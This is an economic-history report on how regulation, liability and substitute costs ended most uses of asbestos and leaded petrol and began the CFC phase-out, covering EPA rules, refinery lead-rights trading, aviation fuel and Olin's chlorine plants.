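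The ruling made most asbestos products legal again, which created something close to an experiment. Cement pipe had taken roughly 200,000 tons of fibre a year in the early 1970s, and the ban on it never took effect. Yet by 2000, roofing, gaskets and brakes accounted for 95 percent of the 14,600 tons still in use, leaving less than 1,000 tons for pipe and everything else. Vinyl floor tile is an even clearer case. In 2018 EPA proposed a rule to stop companies from resuming abandoned uses, including floor tile, without its approval. Asbestos tile had been lawful for most of the previous three decades, but no American company was making it.

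So something other than a federal product ban kept these uses from coming back. This evidence does not show how much lawsuits contributed, because workplace limits still applied, plastic pipe had itself become cheap, and homeowners had come to fear asbestos. Flanagan attributes the displacement to "health and liability issues" but does not say how much each contributed.

### Countries with fewer lawsuits

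If the threat of lawsuits mattered a great deal, asbestos should have kept more of its market in countries where its use is still legal and injured workers rarely win large damages. World consumption figures are consistent with this. An estimated 930,000 tons were used in 2025, mostly in cement pipe, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. In 2017 the largest consumers were India, China, Russia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. The price of an asbestos-cement roof in these countries covers the cement and cheap fibre, but very little of the later cost of illness.

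But liability is only one of the differences. China, Russia and Kazakhstan mine their own asbestos, so a ban would close domestic mines as well as factories. Poorer buyers may also care more about saving a little on a roof. Western Europe had far fewer asbestos lawsuits than the United States and still gave up asbestos, largely through national bans and then a European Union ban that took full effect in 2005.

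World asbestos consumption fell from about 4.7 million tons in 1980 to about 2 million in 2000, and is now less than half that. Some of the earlier decline was unrelated to health, because the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 sharply reduced demand there. Some of the recent decline may reflect revised estimates rather than lower use. *Asbestos* (Flanagan), the previous year's edition of the Geological Survey summary, put world use at between 1.1 million and 1.4 million tons a year through 2024 and projected that it would hold steady. The newer edition cuts the estimate of Russian production in 2024 from 600,000 tons to 306,900, based on revised reports.

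Governments that hesitate to ban asbestos usually cite the cost. Ukraine's health ministry ordered a ban in 2017, but the justice ministry repealed it in April 2018 because of the expected damage to the asbestos-cement and construction industries. The main study of such effects is the World Health Organization's *Asbestos: Economic Assessment of Bans and Declining Production and Consumption* (Allen et al., 2017). It compared national income before and after bans in other countries and found no lasting fall. Job losses in regions that had produced asbestos were temporary.

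This is reassuring about national economies, but the test is too coarse to detect the costs to companies that used asbestos. Asbestos makes up such a small part of a modern economy that a ban could double the costs of every company using it without visibly changing national income. Many governments, including the United States, also acted after most users had already stopped using asbestos, so their bans had less to disrupt.

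A ban can also fail to stop the people who profit most from the harmful product. Brazil's supreme court ruled against the extraction, sale and use of asbestos in 2017 and upheld that ruling in 2023. The country's only producer still mined about 150,000 tons in 2025, relying on a state law that allows mining for export.

### Why chlorine makers kept using it

Chlorine manufacturers accounted for about a third of American asbestos use in 2010. By 2015 they were the only companies in the country still buying raw fibre.

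They make chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water, which also yields hydrogen and caustic soda (sodium hydroxide, an industrial alkali). The equipment has to keep the products apart, because chlorine and hydrogen can explode when mixed and chlorine reacts with caustic soda. Manufacturers have used three kinds of cell to do this.

- In a mercury cell, the sodium dissolves into a stream of liquid mercury, which carries it to a separate vessel to react with water. Some mercury escapes, and it accumulates in fish and in the people who eat them.
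- In a diaphragm cell, a porous sheet, traditionally of asbestos, separates the two electrodes. Salt water seeps through it, so the caustic soda comes out weak and salty.
- In a membrane cell, a plastic film lets sodium through but holds back most of the chloride. The caustic soda is purer and about four times as concentrated, and the cell generally uses less energy.

Membrane cells, the cleanest of these, spread slowly. Their share of American capacity rose from less than 1 percent in 1975 to 20 percent in 2001, while that of diaphragm cells fell only from 73 percent to 67 percent.

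Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on Technology Diffusion*, asked whether regulation had sped up the change. They followed individual plants from 1976 to 2001 using a hazard model, which estimates the chance that something will happen to a plant in a given year if it has not happened already. The form they used is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(X′β)

Here h(t) is the chance that a plant converts in year t, and h₀(t) is a baseline chance common to all plants. X lists a plant's circumstances, such as its size, the price of chlorine and the rules that apply to it, and β measures how strongly each circumstance raises or lowers the chance. They then ran the same kind of model for closures.

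Of the 51 plants with complete data, eight adopted membrane cells. A typical plant had a 1.3 percent chance of switching in any given year, and no environmental rule changed that chance by a statistically significant amount. Plants with mercury cells, which faced the strictest controls, were no more likely to convert than plants with asbestos diaphragms. Requiring plants to publish their toxic emissions made no clear difference either.

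Two rules aimed at industries that bought chlorine made chlorine plants much more likely to close. In a sample of 55 plants, 21 closed, and a typical plant had a 2.1 percent chance of closing each year. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, added 15 percentage points to that chance for plants that supplied makers of CFCs and related chemicals. A 1998 rule on pollution from pulp and paper mills, which had used chlorine as a bleach, added 11 points for plants attached to such mills. Most of the plants that closed used mercury or diaphragm cells, so the closures alone raised membrane cells' share of the industry.

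The contrast rests on few events, including only eight conversions, so the model could easily miss a rule that doubled the chance of converting. The effects on closure also lose statistical significance when the model allows the baseline chance of closure to rise over time, and Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that these results are less robust than those on conversion. The general pattern is more secure, because a simple count also shows that closures contributed most to the spread of membrane technology, followed by conversions and then new plants.

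Conversion cost explains why an owner would rather close an old plant than convert it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an existing plant makes chlorine for $200 a ton using asbestos diaphragms. Membrane cells would cut its running cost to $170, but buying them would add $60 a ton over their life, for a total of $230, so the owner keeps the diaphragms. A company building a new plant has to buy cells either way. If new diaphragm cells add $40 a ton, chlorine costs $240 with diaphragms and $230 with membranes, so the company chooses membranes. A rule that adds $20 a ton to the old plant's costs raises them to $220, still below the $230 for converting. If lower demand then pushes the price of chlorine down to $190, the plant loses money with either technology, and the owner shuts it.

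Other results from the model fit this account. When chlorine prices were 10 percent higher, the yearly chance of conversion fell by about a quarter of a percentage point, perhaps because stopping production to change a plant's cells loses more revenue when prices are high. Plants attached to paper mills or plastics factories were much less likely to convert. More than half of chlorine plants share a site with another kind of factory, which may depend on the plant's output every day.

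Lawsuits had ended many other uses of asbestos, but they put little pressure on these chlorine plants. The fibre stays inside sealed equipment for most of its life, the chlorine contains none, and the workers most exposed are usually employees who cannot sue. If EPA's figures are right, making the plants pay for all the harm they caused would have changed little. The agency valued the cancers its 2024 rule would prevent at $3,000 to $6,000 a year across chlorine, car brakes and one type of gasket. That estimate leaves out asbestosis and several uses that EPA could not measure, but the true figure would have to be thousands of times higher to match the cost of new cells.

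### The 2024 rule

Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. EPA now decides, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must regulate the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable. In March 2024, EPA used that power to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commerce.

| Use | Last permitted date |
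|---|---|
| Importing fibre for chlorine plants | May 2024 |
| Car brakes, oilfield brake blocks, most gaskets | Six months to two years after May 2024 |
| Chlorine plants switching to asbestos-free diaphragms | May 2029 |
| Chlorine plants switching to membranes (one owner with three plants) | 2029, 2032 and 2036, one plant at a time |
| Gaskets for making titanium dioxide and processing nuclear material | 2029 |
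| Gaskets for nuclear waste at the Savannah River site | End of 2037 |

Three companies owned the eight chlorine plants affected, which had about a third of the country's chlorine capacity. EPA expected conversion to cost them $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion in total. The whole industry imported $1.13 million worth of asbestos fibre in 2018. Conversion would therefore cost about as much as 2,500 years of fibre at that rate, and no plausible tax on the fibre could have persuaded the owners to convert.

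The companies would recover much of the investment through lower energy use and a better grade of caustic soda. EPA also assumed that they would eventually convert without a rule, so it counted only the cost of making them do it sooner. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the result ranged from a cost of $7 million a year to a saving of $1 million. At 7 percent, it was a cost of $34 million to $43 million a year. The interest rate matters because the companies pay for the cells now and recover the money over decades. A government that takes a long view might conclude that membranes already cost about the same as asbestos, while a company that expects a higher return on its capital would wait to convert.

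That calculation does not hold for every plant. In its *Petition Under Section 6(g) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), Olin Corporation, the largest American chlorine producer, asks EPA for two more years, until May 2031. Olin estimates that membranes would cost it more than $3 billion. Neighbouring factories use the weak caustic soda from its diaphragm cells directly, so Olin would have to dilute the stronger soda from membrane cells with salt water, which would cancel nearly all the energy savings. Asbestos-free diaphragms would cost 10 to 15 percent as much as membranes, but Olin has only one facility for building the cells.

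Current asbestos-free diaphragms contain more PFAS, a family of very persistent synthetic chemicals, than asbestos ones do. EPA acknowledged this in the rule and recommended moving to safer materials when possible. Olin has applied for a patent on a PFAS-free diaphragm material that it expects to cost less than asbestos, and it describes the work as progress made since the rule came out. If the material performs as hoped, this will be a case of induced innovation, in which a ban led an industry that had relied on asbestos for generations to develop a cheaper substitute.

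Olin is asking for an extension, so it has reason to overstate its difficulties. A four-year conversion programme beginning in 2028 would also run past the deadline it requests. Its actions so far resemble the earlier pattern. It planned to close one of its three asbestos units in the first half of 2026, partly because of the rule, and says it would have to close another without the extension.

Olin had also joined the chemical industry's lawsuit against the rule. The American Chemistry Council (2026) and three state associations argued, among other things, that EPA had not considered any real alternative to a ban, much as manufacturers had argued in 1991. Unions and health groups also sued, because they thought the rule was too weak. EPA considered reopening the rule in 2025 and then decided to defend it. Olin withdrew on 6 May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s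 Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026) reports that it wanted to concentrate on its request for more time. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Olin Corporation Withdraws from Industry Legal Challenge to Overturn EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos* (2026) adds that Olin now supports a bill in Congress to ban all asbestos. A company already committed to converting has less to fear from a ban, which would also bind its competitors.

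Borst (2026) reported in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* that the judges at the 1 June hearing asked almost entirely about whether any of the challengers had standing, meaning a proven injury that entitles them to sue. On 19 November the court dismissed every challenge for lack of standing. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, faulted the industry associations for saying almost nothing in their opening brief about who their members were or how the rule harmed them. Olin, which the rule regulates directly, might have shown standing if it had stayed in the case.

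The court that overturned the previous asbestos ban has therefore left this one in place, but no judge has ruled on whether EPA justified it. Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court examined the merits of a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, and struck it down (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). The asbestos rule does not cover asbestos already in older buildings. EPA plans to propose a separate rule for that by June 2027.

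## Leaded petrol: a substitute that cost more and needed a rule

Refiners knew how to make petrol perform as well without lead before they began adding it, but they kept using lead because every alternative cost more. No substitute undercut lead on price the way gas undercut coal. Lawsuits mattered far less than they did for asbestos, because nobody could show whose petrol had put the lead in a particular child's blood. Governments removed lead from petrol by law, and the United States let refiners trade the right to use the lead that was still allowed.

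### Why refiners chose lead

A petrol engine squeezes a mixture of air and fuel before a spark lights it. Squeezing harder gets more power from each gallon, but past a certain point some of the mixture ignites by itself. This is called knock, and it wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock.

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors led by Thomas Midgley found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon of petrol stopped engine knock. Alcohol also worked, but refiners had to replace at least a tenth of the fuel with it to get a similar effect. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes the adoption of lead to its low cost compared with alcohol and to ignorance of its dangers.

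The second reason is only partly right. In October 1924 the concentrated additive killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and the US Surgeon General called a conference about it the following May. Lead's defenders said that nothing else would work. The historian William Kovarik argues that General Motors knew alcohol would, and favoured lead partly because the company could patent it. In 1926, after a study of only a few months, an expert committee found no good grounds for a ban. Patents may explain why General Motors promoted lead, but the refiners who bought it were mostly saving money. In the 1960s Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, told refiners in its *Evaluation of Use vs. Non-Use of TEL in Gasoline* that lead compounds "are used for economic reasons".

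Refiners could also raise octane by changing the petrol itself, for example through isomerization, which rearranges straight molecules into branched ones that resist knock better. When the United States took nearly all the lead out, isomerization supplied about 40 percent of the missing octane, additives such as MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether) about a third, and other refinery processes most of the rest. MTBE later leaked from storage tanks into groundwater, and several states banned it, so part of the change was a regrettable substitution.

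### Unleaded fuel for new cars, less lead in the rest

Two American rules reduced the use of lead, and the first had little to do with lead's effects on health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led carmakers to fit catalytic converters, which remove other pollutants from the exhaust. Lead destroys the converters, so from July 1974 most filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol. Converters became standard in the 1975 model year, and new cars that had them also had to have a filler inlet that accepted only the nozzle of an unleaded pump.

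The second rule limited how much lead a refinery could use. EPA meant it to begin in 1975 but put it off until October 1979. At first the limit applied to the average across a refinery's leaded and unleaded petrol, so a refinery could comply by making more unleaded. Under a limit of 0.5 grams per gallon, it could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon if half its output was unleaded, and 2.5 grams if 80 percent was. In 1982 EPA closed this loophole by applying the limit to leaded petrol alone.

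| From | Limit for most refineries, grams of lead per gallon | Averaged over | Trading between refineries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, or 0.8 for a refinery that raised its unleaded output enough | All petrol | No |
| October 1980 | 0.5 | All petrol | No |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded petrol | Between refineries in the same size class |
| July 1983 | 1.1 | Leaded petrol | Between all refineries |
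| January 1985 | 1.1 | Leaded petrol | Yes, and refineries could save rights for later |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded petrol | Yes, with saving |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded petrol | Saved rights only |
| January 1988 | 0.1 | Leaded petrol | No |
| January 1996 | Ban on lead additives in road fuel | – | – |

Makers of lead additives argued in the early 1980s that the limits were unnecessary, because lead would disappear anyway as drivers scrapped their older cars. Scrapping would have reduced lead use, but more slowly. With the limits, lead use had fallen by 1981 to a level that scrapping alone would not have reached until about 1987. Newell and Rogers report that the limits accounted for 36 percent of the fall between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead. The turnover of cars accounted for the rest, but this too was largely an effect of law, because the converter rule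 meant that newer cars needed unleaded fuel.

### Why refiners defended the limits

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the limits on lead in petrol, which was widely expected to weaken them. Most refiners wanted weaker limits. Fourteen months later EPA issued a stricter rule, and by then many of the same refiners had publicly opposed loosening the old one. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, gives two explanations: the public was firmly against more lead, and refiners who had already invested in other ways of raising octane cared more about competing on equal terms than about deregulation.

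The old rule let the smallest refineries use up to 2.65 grams of lead a gallon, while large ones had to meet a limit of 0.5. At the prices refiners later paid for lead rights, up to about 1 cent a gram, that difference was worth around 2 cents a gallon. If EPA relaxed the limit, a large refiner that had already bought its equipment couldn't get the money back, and its competitors would avoid the same expense. Such a refiner gained more from keeping the limit and ending the small refineries' exemption. Olin's change of position on the asbestos ban followed a similar logic.

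Commercial interest alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Nearly 100 people testified on the proposal to allow more lead, according to an April 1982 *Science News* headline, and the Centers for Disease Control published new evidence of harm that year. CARB, California's air pollution agency, concluded the same year that a single limit for all producers was less likely to give any of them an unfair advantage.

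Small refineries often lacked the equipment to replace lead and were already losing favourable treatment under federal oil price controls. EPA therefore let refineries that could do without lead sell their rights to use it to the small ones. Analysts at the agency had proposed trading earlier, with little success. Loeb argues that trading's main contribution was political, because it let the administration tighten the lead limit while keeping its promise of regulatory relief.

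Some small refiners sued and won a partial victory. In January 1983, a federal appeals court struck down an interim limit of 1.90 grams for certain small refineries. The court thought EPA had little evidence that an untested market in lead credits would develop fast enough for these refineries to comply (*Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA*, 1983). It had reason to be cautious, since traded rights covered only about 7 percent of the lead in use in the third quarter of that year. By the second quarter of 1987, they covered over 50 percent.

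### How refineries traded and saved lead rights

The system worked in quarterly periods.

1. EPA set a limit for each leaded gallon. A refinery's allowance was that limit multiplied by the number of leaded gallons it made.
2. A refinery that used more than its allowance could assign the excess, on paper, to one that had used less. The two agreed on a price, and EPA took no part in the bargaining.
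3. Each refinery reported its output, the lead it had used and the names of its trading partners. To test compliance, EPA took the lead used, subtracted any rights bought, added any rights sold, and divided the result by the number of leaded gallons.
4. During 1985, a refinery could bank rights it had not used and then spend or sell them until the end of 1987. It earned nothing for going below 0.1 grams a gallon, because EPA believed that older engines needed about that much.

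A hypothetical example shows why trading saved money. Two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol a quarter, with 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. The limit falls to 0.5 grams, so together they must remove 120 million grams. The large refinery has modern equipment and can remove lead for 2 cents a gram, while the small one pays 6 cents. If they can trade, the large refinery cuts its lead to 0.1 grams per gallon and sells the small one the rights to 40 million grams at 4 cents a gram.

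| | Large refinery | Small refinery | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead removed without trading, grams | 60 million | 60 million | 120 million |
| Cost without trading | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | $4.8 million |
| Lead removed with trading, grams | 100 million | 20 million | 120 million |
| Cost of removal with trading | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Payment for rights | Receives $1.6 million | Pays $1.6 million | 0 |
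| Net cost with trading | $0.4 million | $2.8 million | $3.2 million |

Each refinery saves $800,000, and the same amount of lead reaches the air. The small refinery now uses nine times as much lead as the large one. That would matter for some pollutants, but drivers burn the petrol all over the country, so people near the small refinery are not much worse off.

Banking similarly let refiners remove extra lead early in 1985, when it was cheap to do so, and use the resulting rights after the limit fell to 0.1 grams per gallon. EPA predicted that they would bank at most 9.1 billion grams and save up to $226 million, but they banked 10.6 billion grams. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading itself saved hundreds of millions of dollars, though nobody collected full records of prices.

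### How far unleaded was from cost parity

A refiner would pay up to the amount it saved by using one more gram of lead instead of getting the same octane another way, so the price of a lead right shows what lead was worth at the margin. Rights usually cost less than 1 cent a gram under the 1.1-gram limit, and they cost 2 to 5 cents after banking began.

Each further reduction in lead became more expensive because octane rises roughly with the logarithm of the lead content, as Kerr and Newell (2001) explain in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*. Cutting lead from 0.2 grams a gallon to 0.1 therefore loses about as much octane as cutting it from 2 grams to 1. Even so, at 2 to 5 cents a gram, removing the 0.4 grams between the 1985 and 1986 limits cost only about 1 or 2 cents a gallon. Wholesale prices also suggested that unleaded cost less than 2 cents a gallon more than leaded.

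Unleaded petrol cost about 7 cents a gallon more than leaded at the pump, a gap EPA attributed mainly to marketing. A driver who used 500 gallons a year therefore saved $35 by buying leaded, but lost part of that to maintenance, because lead corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs. EPA estimated that removing lead would save about $0.0017 a mile in maintenance, or $17 for a car driven 10,000 miles. If unleaded had cost only 2 cents a gallon more, the driver would have paid an extra $10 for fuel and still saved money overall. On these figures, unleaded already cost no more than leaded in real resources, but few drivers would have known that.

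Some drivers of newer cars built for unleaded petrol bought leaded anyway, forcing the wrong nozzle into the tank or widening the inlet. EPA's surveys in the early 1980s found signs of this in more than a tenth of cars built for unleaded. Leaded petrol ruined the catalytic converter, which the driver might never notice, and other people breathed the extra pollution. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) names this fuel switching as one of two major factors behind the stricter limits. A limit of 0.1 grams of lead per gallon would make leaded petrol almost as expensive to refine as unleaded, but filling stations could still sell it for less. When EPA announced the limit, it was still asking for evidence on whether the change would reduce fuel switching.

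The agency expected the 0.1-gram limit to cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and to bring benefits of $7.8 billion. Three quarters of those benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, the least settled part of the science at the time. The remaining benefits were still about three times the cost, and savings on maintenance and fuel alone came to $1.1 billion.

### What the limits did to refineries

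Kerr and Newell tested whether the limits led refineries to adopt isomerization, a process refiners use almost entirely to raise octane. They followed nearly every refinery in the country, 378 in all, from 1971 to 1995, and 63 of them adopted it. To estimate each refinery's yearly chance of adopting it, they used the same kind of hazard model that Snyder and colleagues applied to chlorine plants.

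| Circumstance | Coefficient | Effect on the yearly chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation moves one tenth of the way from no limit to no lead | 0.33 | 39% higher |
| Refinery already has a catalytic reformer, a sign of modern equipment | 1.95 | 7 times as high |
| Refinery is larger by 10% of the average | 0.04 | 4% higher |
| Parent company is larger by 10% of the average | −0.06 | 6% lower |
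| Other refineries in the region increase by 10% of the average | −0.16 | 15% lower |
| Equipment costs 10% more | −0.26 | 23% lower, but not statistically significant |

The effect of regulation is large enough to explain virtually all the adoptions. The chlorine study found no such effect on conversions, and a likely reason is the cost of conversion. A small isomerization unit cost about $2.6 million in 1986, and a refinery could add one at any time without replacing anything else, whereas a chlorine maker had to replace its cells. The refinery study also covered far more adoptions, which made an effect easier to detect.

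Kerr and Newell also asked whether trading changed which refineries adopted equipment for removing lead. In the two-refinery example, suppose a machine cuts the cost of removing a gram of lead by 1 cent. Without trading, each refinery removes 60 million grams a quarter, so the machine would save either one $600,000. With trading, the large refinery removes 100 million grams and would save $1 million, while the small one removes 20 million and would save $200,000. Trading should therefore encourage adoption at the refineries that remove the most lead.

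The data are broadly consistent with this. The gap in adoption between low-cost and high-cost refineries was much wider when the rules were flexible. However, adding up the coefficients implies that even a large refinery with modern equipment was about 40 percent less likely to adopt in flexible years than under an equally strict individual limit, and a small one with the same equipment was about 90 percent less likely. In a second version of the model, flexibility raised the chance of adoption only for refineries that were at least 80 percent likely to be sellers of rights.

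These comparisons are weaker because the "flexible" years include 1971 to 1978, before any limit on refineries took effect. In the study's favour, its model fits best when the change in behaviour comes at the end of 1987, exactly when trading ended. Newell and Rogers accept that a rigid limit might have spread the technology further, but they answer that the aim was to remove lead at the lowest cost, and installing the technology in the wrong refinery adds to the cost without removing more lead.

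### Cheating in the market for lead rights

Because the allowance depended on how much leaded petrol a firm made, anyone who added to the volume of leaded petrol could create rights. A service station that mixed 1,000 gallons of alcohol into 9,000 gallons of leaded petrol earned 1,100 grams of rights to sell, or 1.1 grams for each extra gallon. Alcohol, which had lost to lead in the 1920s because it was more expensive, had become a cheap way to comply with the lead limit. EPA had planned for about 250 refineries, but about 300 such alcohol blenders were reporting trades by the start of 1985, and their number doubled within a year.

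The blenders' reports were full of mistakes, and invalid rights could pass through several buyers while staff corrected the reports by hand. Some firms claimed rights for petrol that did not exist. EPA could check how much lead a refinery bought against the additive makers' sales, but it had no similar check on gallons of petrol. GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in 1986 that EPA's controls relied on data the participants reported themselves.

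Many small refiners committed most of the violations, though EPA had expected a few large ones to. Through the end of 1986, EPA found violations by looking for inconsistencies in reports, and issued 71 notices proposing $17.8 million in penalties. After it began auditing suspect firms, it issued 17 notices in 1987 alone, proposing more than $54 million. Newell and Rogers think that fixed allowances, or a market open only to refineries, would have prevented much of the trouble. Either change would also have shut out the blenders' alcohol, which was a cheap way to reduce the lead in each gallon.

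### The end of leaded petrol for cars

The American ban on leaded road fuel took effect in January 1996, when almost none was left. EPA had estimated in 1985 that cutting lead from 0.1 grams to zero would cost refiners $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million. It did not impose a ban then because lead protects the valve seats of some old engines. Congress ordered a study of farm machinery, and GAO reported that EPA would wait for the evidence before deciding on a ban.

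Other countries took much longer, although their refiners could copy a tested method. Dozens still sold leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Innospec, which made the additive in England, admitted in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep selling it. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021.

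### Small aircraft still use it

Most piston-engined aircraft in the United States run on a fuel called 100LL. The LL stands for "low lead", but each gallon can contain about 2 grams of lead, some 20 times the 1986 limit for leaded road petrol. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts about 175,000 active aircraft with such engines in its *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). They burned about 180 million gallons in 2023, little more than a thousandth of what American road vehicles use. Many could already fly on UL94, a lower-octane unleaded fuel, but those with high-performance engines cannot.

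Three firms or partnerships have developed 100-octane unleaded fuels. The FAA has concluded that none can be a "drop-in" replacement for 100LL, meaning one that meets the existing 100LL specification.

| Fuel | Approval in summer 2026 | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| G100UL, from GAMI | Nearly all aeroplanes; helicopters pending | Four airports |
| 100R, from Swift Fuels | More than 1,000 engine models, with more pending | On sale since November 2024, with several flight schools among the users |
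| UL100, from LyondellBasell and VP Racing | None; decision expected in spring 2027 | Testing only |

In July the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to the list approved for 100R, Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*. But people may not buy a fuel even if it is approved. The aircraft maker Cirrus has warned that G100UL may damage the sealant in its fuel tanks, and a mechanic's tests found that the fuel harmed paint and rubber seals. The FAA considers the causes hard to establish.

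Leaded aviation fuel averaged $7.69 a gallon in September and more than $11 in Alaska, according to *Full-Service 100LL Average Reaches $7.69* (Ryan, 2026). Nobody knows what an unleaded equivalent would cost at full production, or how much it would cost to convert aircraft to use it. Every aircraft needs at least a new placard, a handbook supplement and a logbook entry, and some will need new pistons or a change to the ignition. A $5,000 modification that lasts ten years would add 50 cents a gallon for an owner who burns 1,000 gallons a year, which is about average, and 5 cents a gallon for a training aircraft that burns 10,000.

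An aircraft owner also has to find the same fuel at the destination. Each of the three unleaded fuels can be mixed with 100LL in the tank, but no developer supports mixing its own with a rival's. Most airports can store only one aviation petrol, so the safe choice is 100LL, which every aircraft can use. About 3,200 airports sell 100LL, while 212 sell an unleaded fuel. Even where both are on sale, buyers often choose leaded. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Montgomery-Gibbs airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while offering an unleaded alternative.

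Liability worked against asbestos, but it favours leaded fuel. Airports and fuel sellers worry more about being sued if an engine fails on a new fuel than about the lead in the fuel they have sold for decades. Fuel sellers' usual insurance covers the cost of the fuel but not the consequences of an accident.

The law also protects leaded fuel for now. Since 2024, airports that accept federal grants have had to keep 100LL available until a suitable replacement exists or the end of 2030 (2032 in Alaska), whichever comes first. Congress wants leaded fuel gone by the same dates, and the FAA says eliminating it will require federal regulations. The FAA must write such a rule because the EPA formally found in 2023 that lead from aircraft endangers public health. The FAA expects to start only after comparing the fuels and will not publish a detailed schedule until late 2027. Ryan (2026), in *Final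 Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*, points out that the plan still does not define how widely available unleaded fuel must be before 100LL can be withdrawn.

Some states have set their own dates for phasing out leaded aviation fuel. California will ban sales from January 2031. Colorado plans a phase-out by 2030 and gives aircraft owners tax credits towards the cost of certification, and Boulder's airport has begun selling UL94 (Ryan, 2026, *Boulder Adds UL94 Under Transition Plan*).

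Leaded fuel could run short before any of these deadlines. One company supplies the American market with tetraethyl lead and has indicated that it will eventually stop making it. The FAA fears that refiners would then have to rely on sources such as China, or that pilots would have to change fuels before their aircraft were ready.

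## CFCs: how a binding limit brought forth the substitutes

In 1928, seven years after finding that lead stopped engine knock, Thomas Midgley and two colleagues at General Motors chose chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as a safe refrigerant. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and cost little to make. The American chemical company DuPont became the world's largest producer. It and its competitors sold CFCs for air conditioning, aerosol sprays, plastic foam and cleaning electronic parts.

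CFCs are so stable that they last for decades in the air, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so it can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared every spring, and by March 1988 other researchers had shown that CFCs were the cause.

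In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. World production and use fell by more than 80 percent within ten years. Economists and diplomats have argued ever since about whether cheap substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty made firms develop them.

### What it cost to replace CFCs in sprays, solvents and refrigerators

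In the mid-1970s, deodorants, hairsprays and similar products caused about half of the damage that emissions were doing to the ozone layer. They were also the easiest use of CFCs to give up. Manufacturers could use hydrocarbon gases as the propellant, or sell the same product as a pump, roll-on or stick. These alternatives cost much less than CFC sprays, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

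American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half after the 1974 warnings, and the household goods company SC Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975. Federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, credits the ban with a fall of nearly 95 percent in American aerosol production, but Andersen and colleagues report that almost every American company had switched from CFCs before the ban took effect.

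Most European companies kept using CFCs, so price alone did not decide who switched. In 1987 sprays still made up more than a third of the world's CFC use, weighted by damage to ozone. European aerosol companies told their governments that no alternatives were available, although the sprays they sold in the United States were already free of CFCs. Sunstein attributes the resistance partly to producers wanting to protect their market and put off the cost of converting.

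Electronics companies used a different compound, CFC-113, to clean circuit boards. In January 1988, AT&T announced that it had developed a water-based cleaner that worked just as well. Other companies found ways to solder that left nothing to clean off, which saved them the solvent and the cleaning step. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont had expected to sell these customers a new chemical, and it lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when they left. One electronics manager explained why the industry had not waited: "The writing was on the wall." These firms could have looked for the savings ten years earlier, but they had little reason to until they expected to lose the solvent.

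Makers of foam food packaging agreed in 1988 to stop using CFCs within a year. Many turned at first to HCFC-22, an existing chemical that damages ozone less.

Substitutes for refrigeration and air conditioning were much harder to find. A refrigerant has to boil at the right temperature and pressure and work with the compressor, seals and lubricant. The best candidates were therefore closely related to CFCs, with hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine. CFC-12, the usual refrigerant in cars, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which has no chlorine to destroy ozone.

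Chemists had known about many of these molecules since the 1930s, but they did not know how to make most of them cheaply in large quantities, whether years of exposure would harm people, or how existing machines would run on them.

Experts advising EPA estimated in 1987 that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Maxwell and Briscoe report projected selling prices five to ten times those of the two main CFCs. S was therefore far above H in the switching condition, and users would also have to pay to redesign their equipment.

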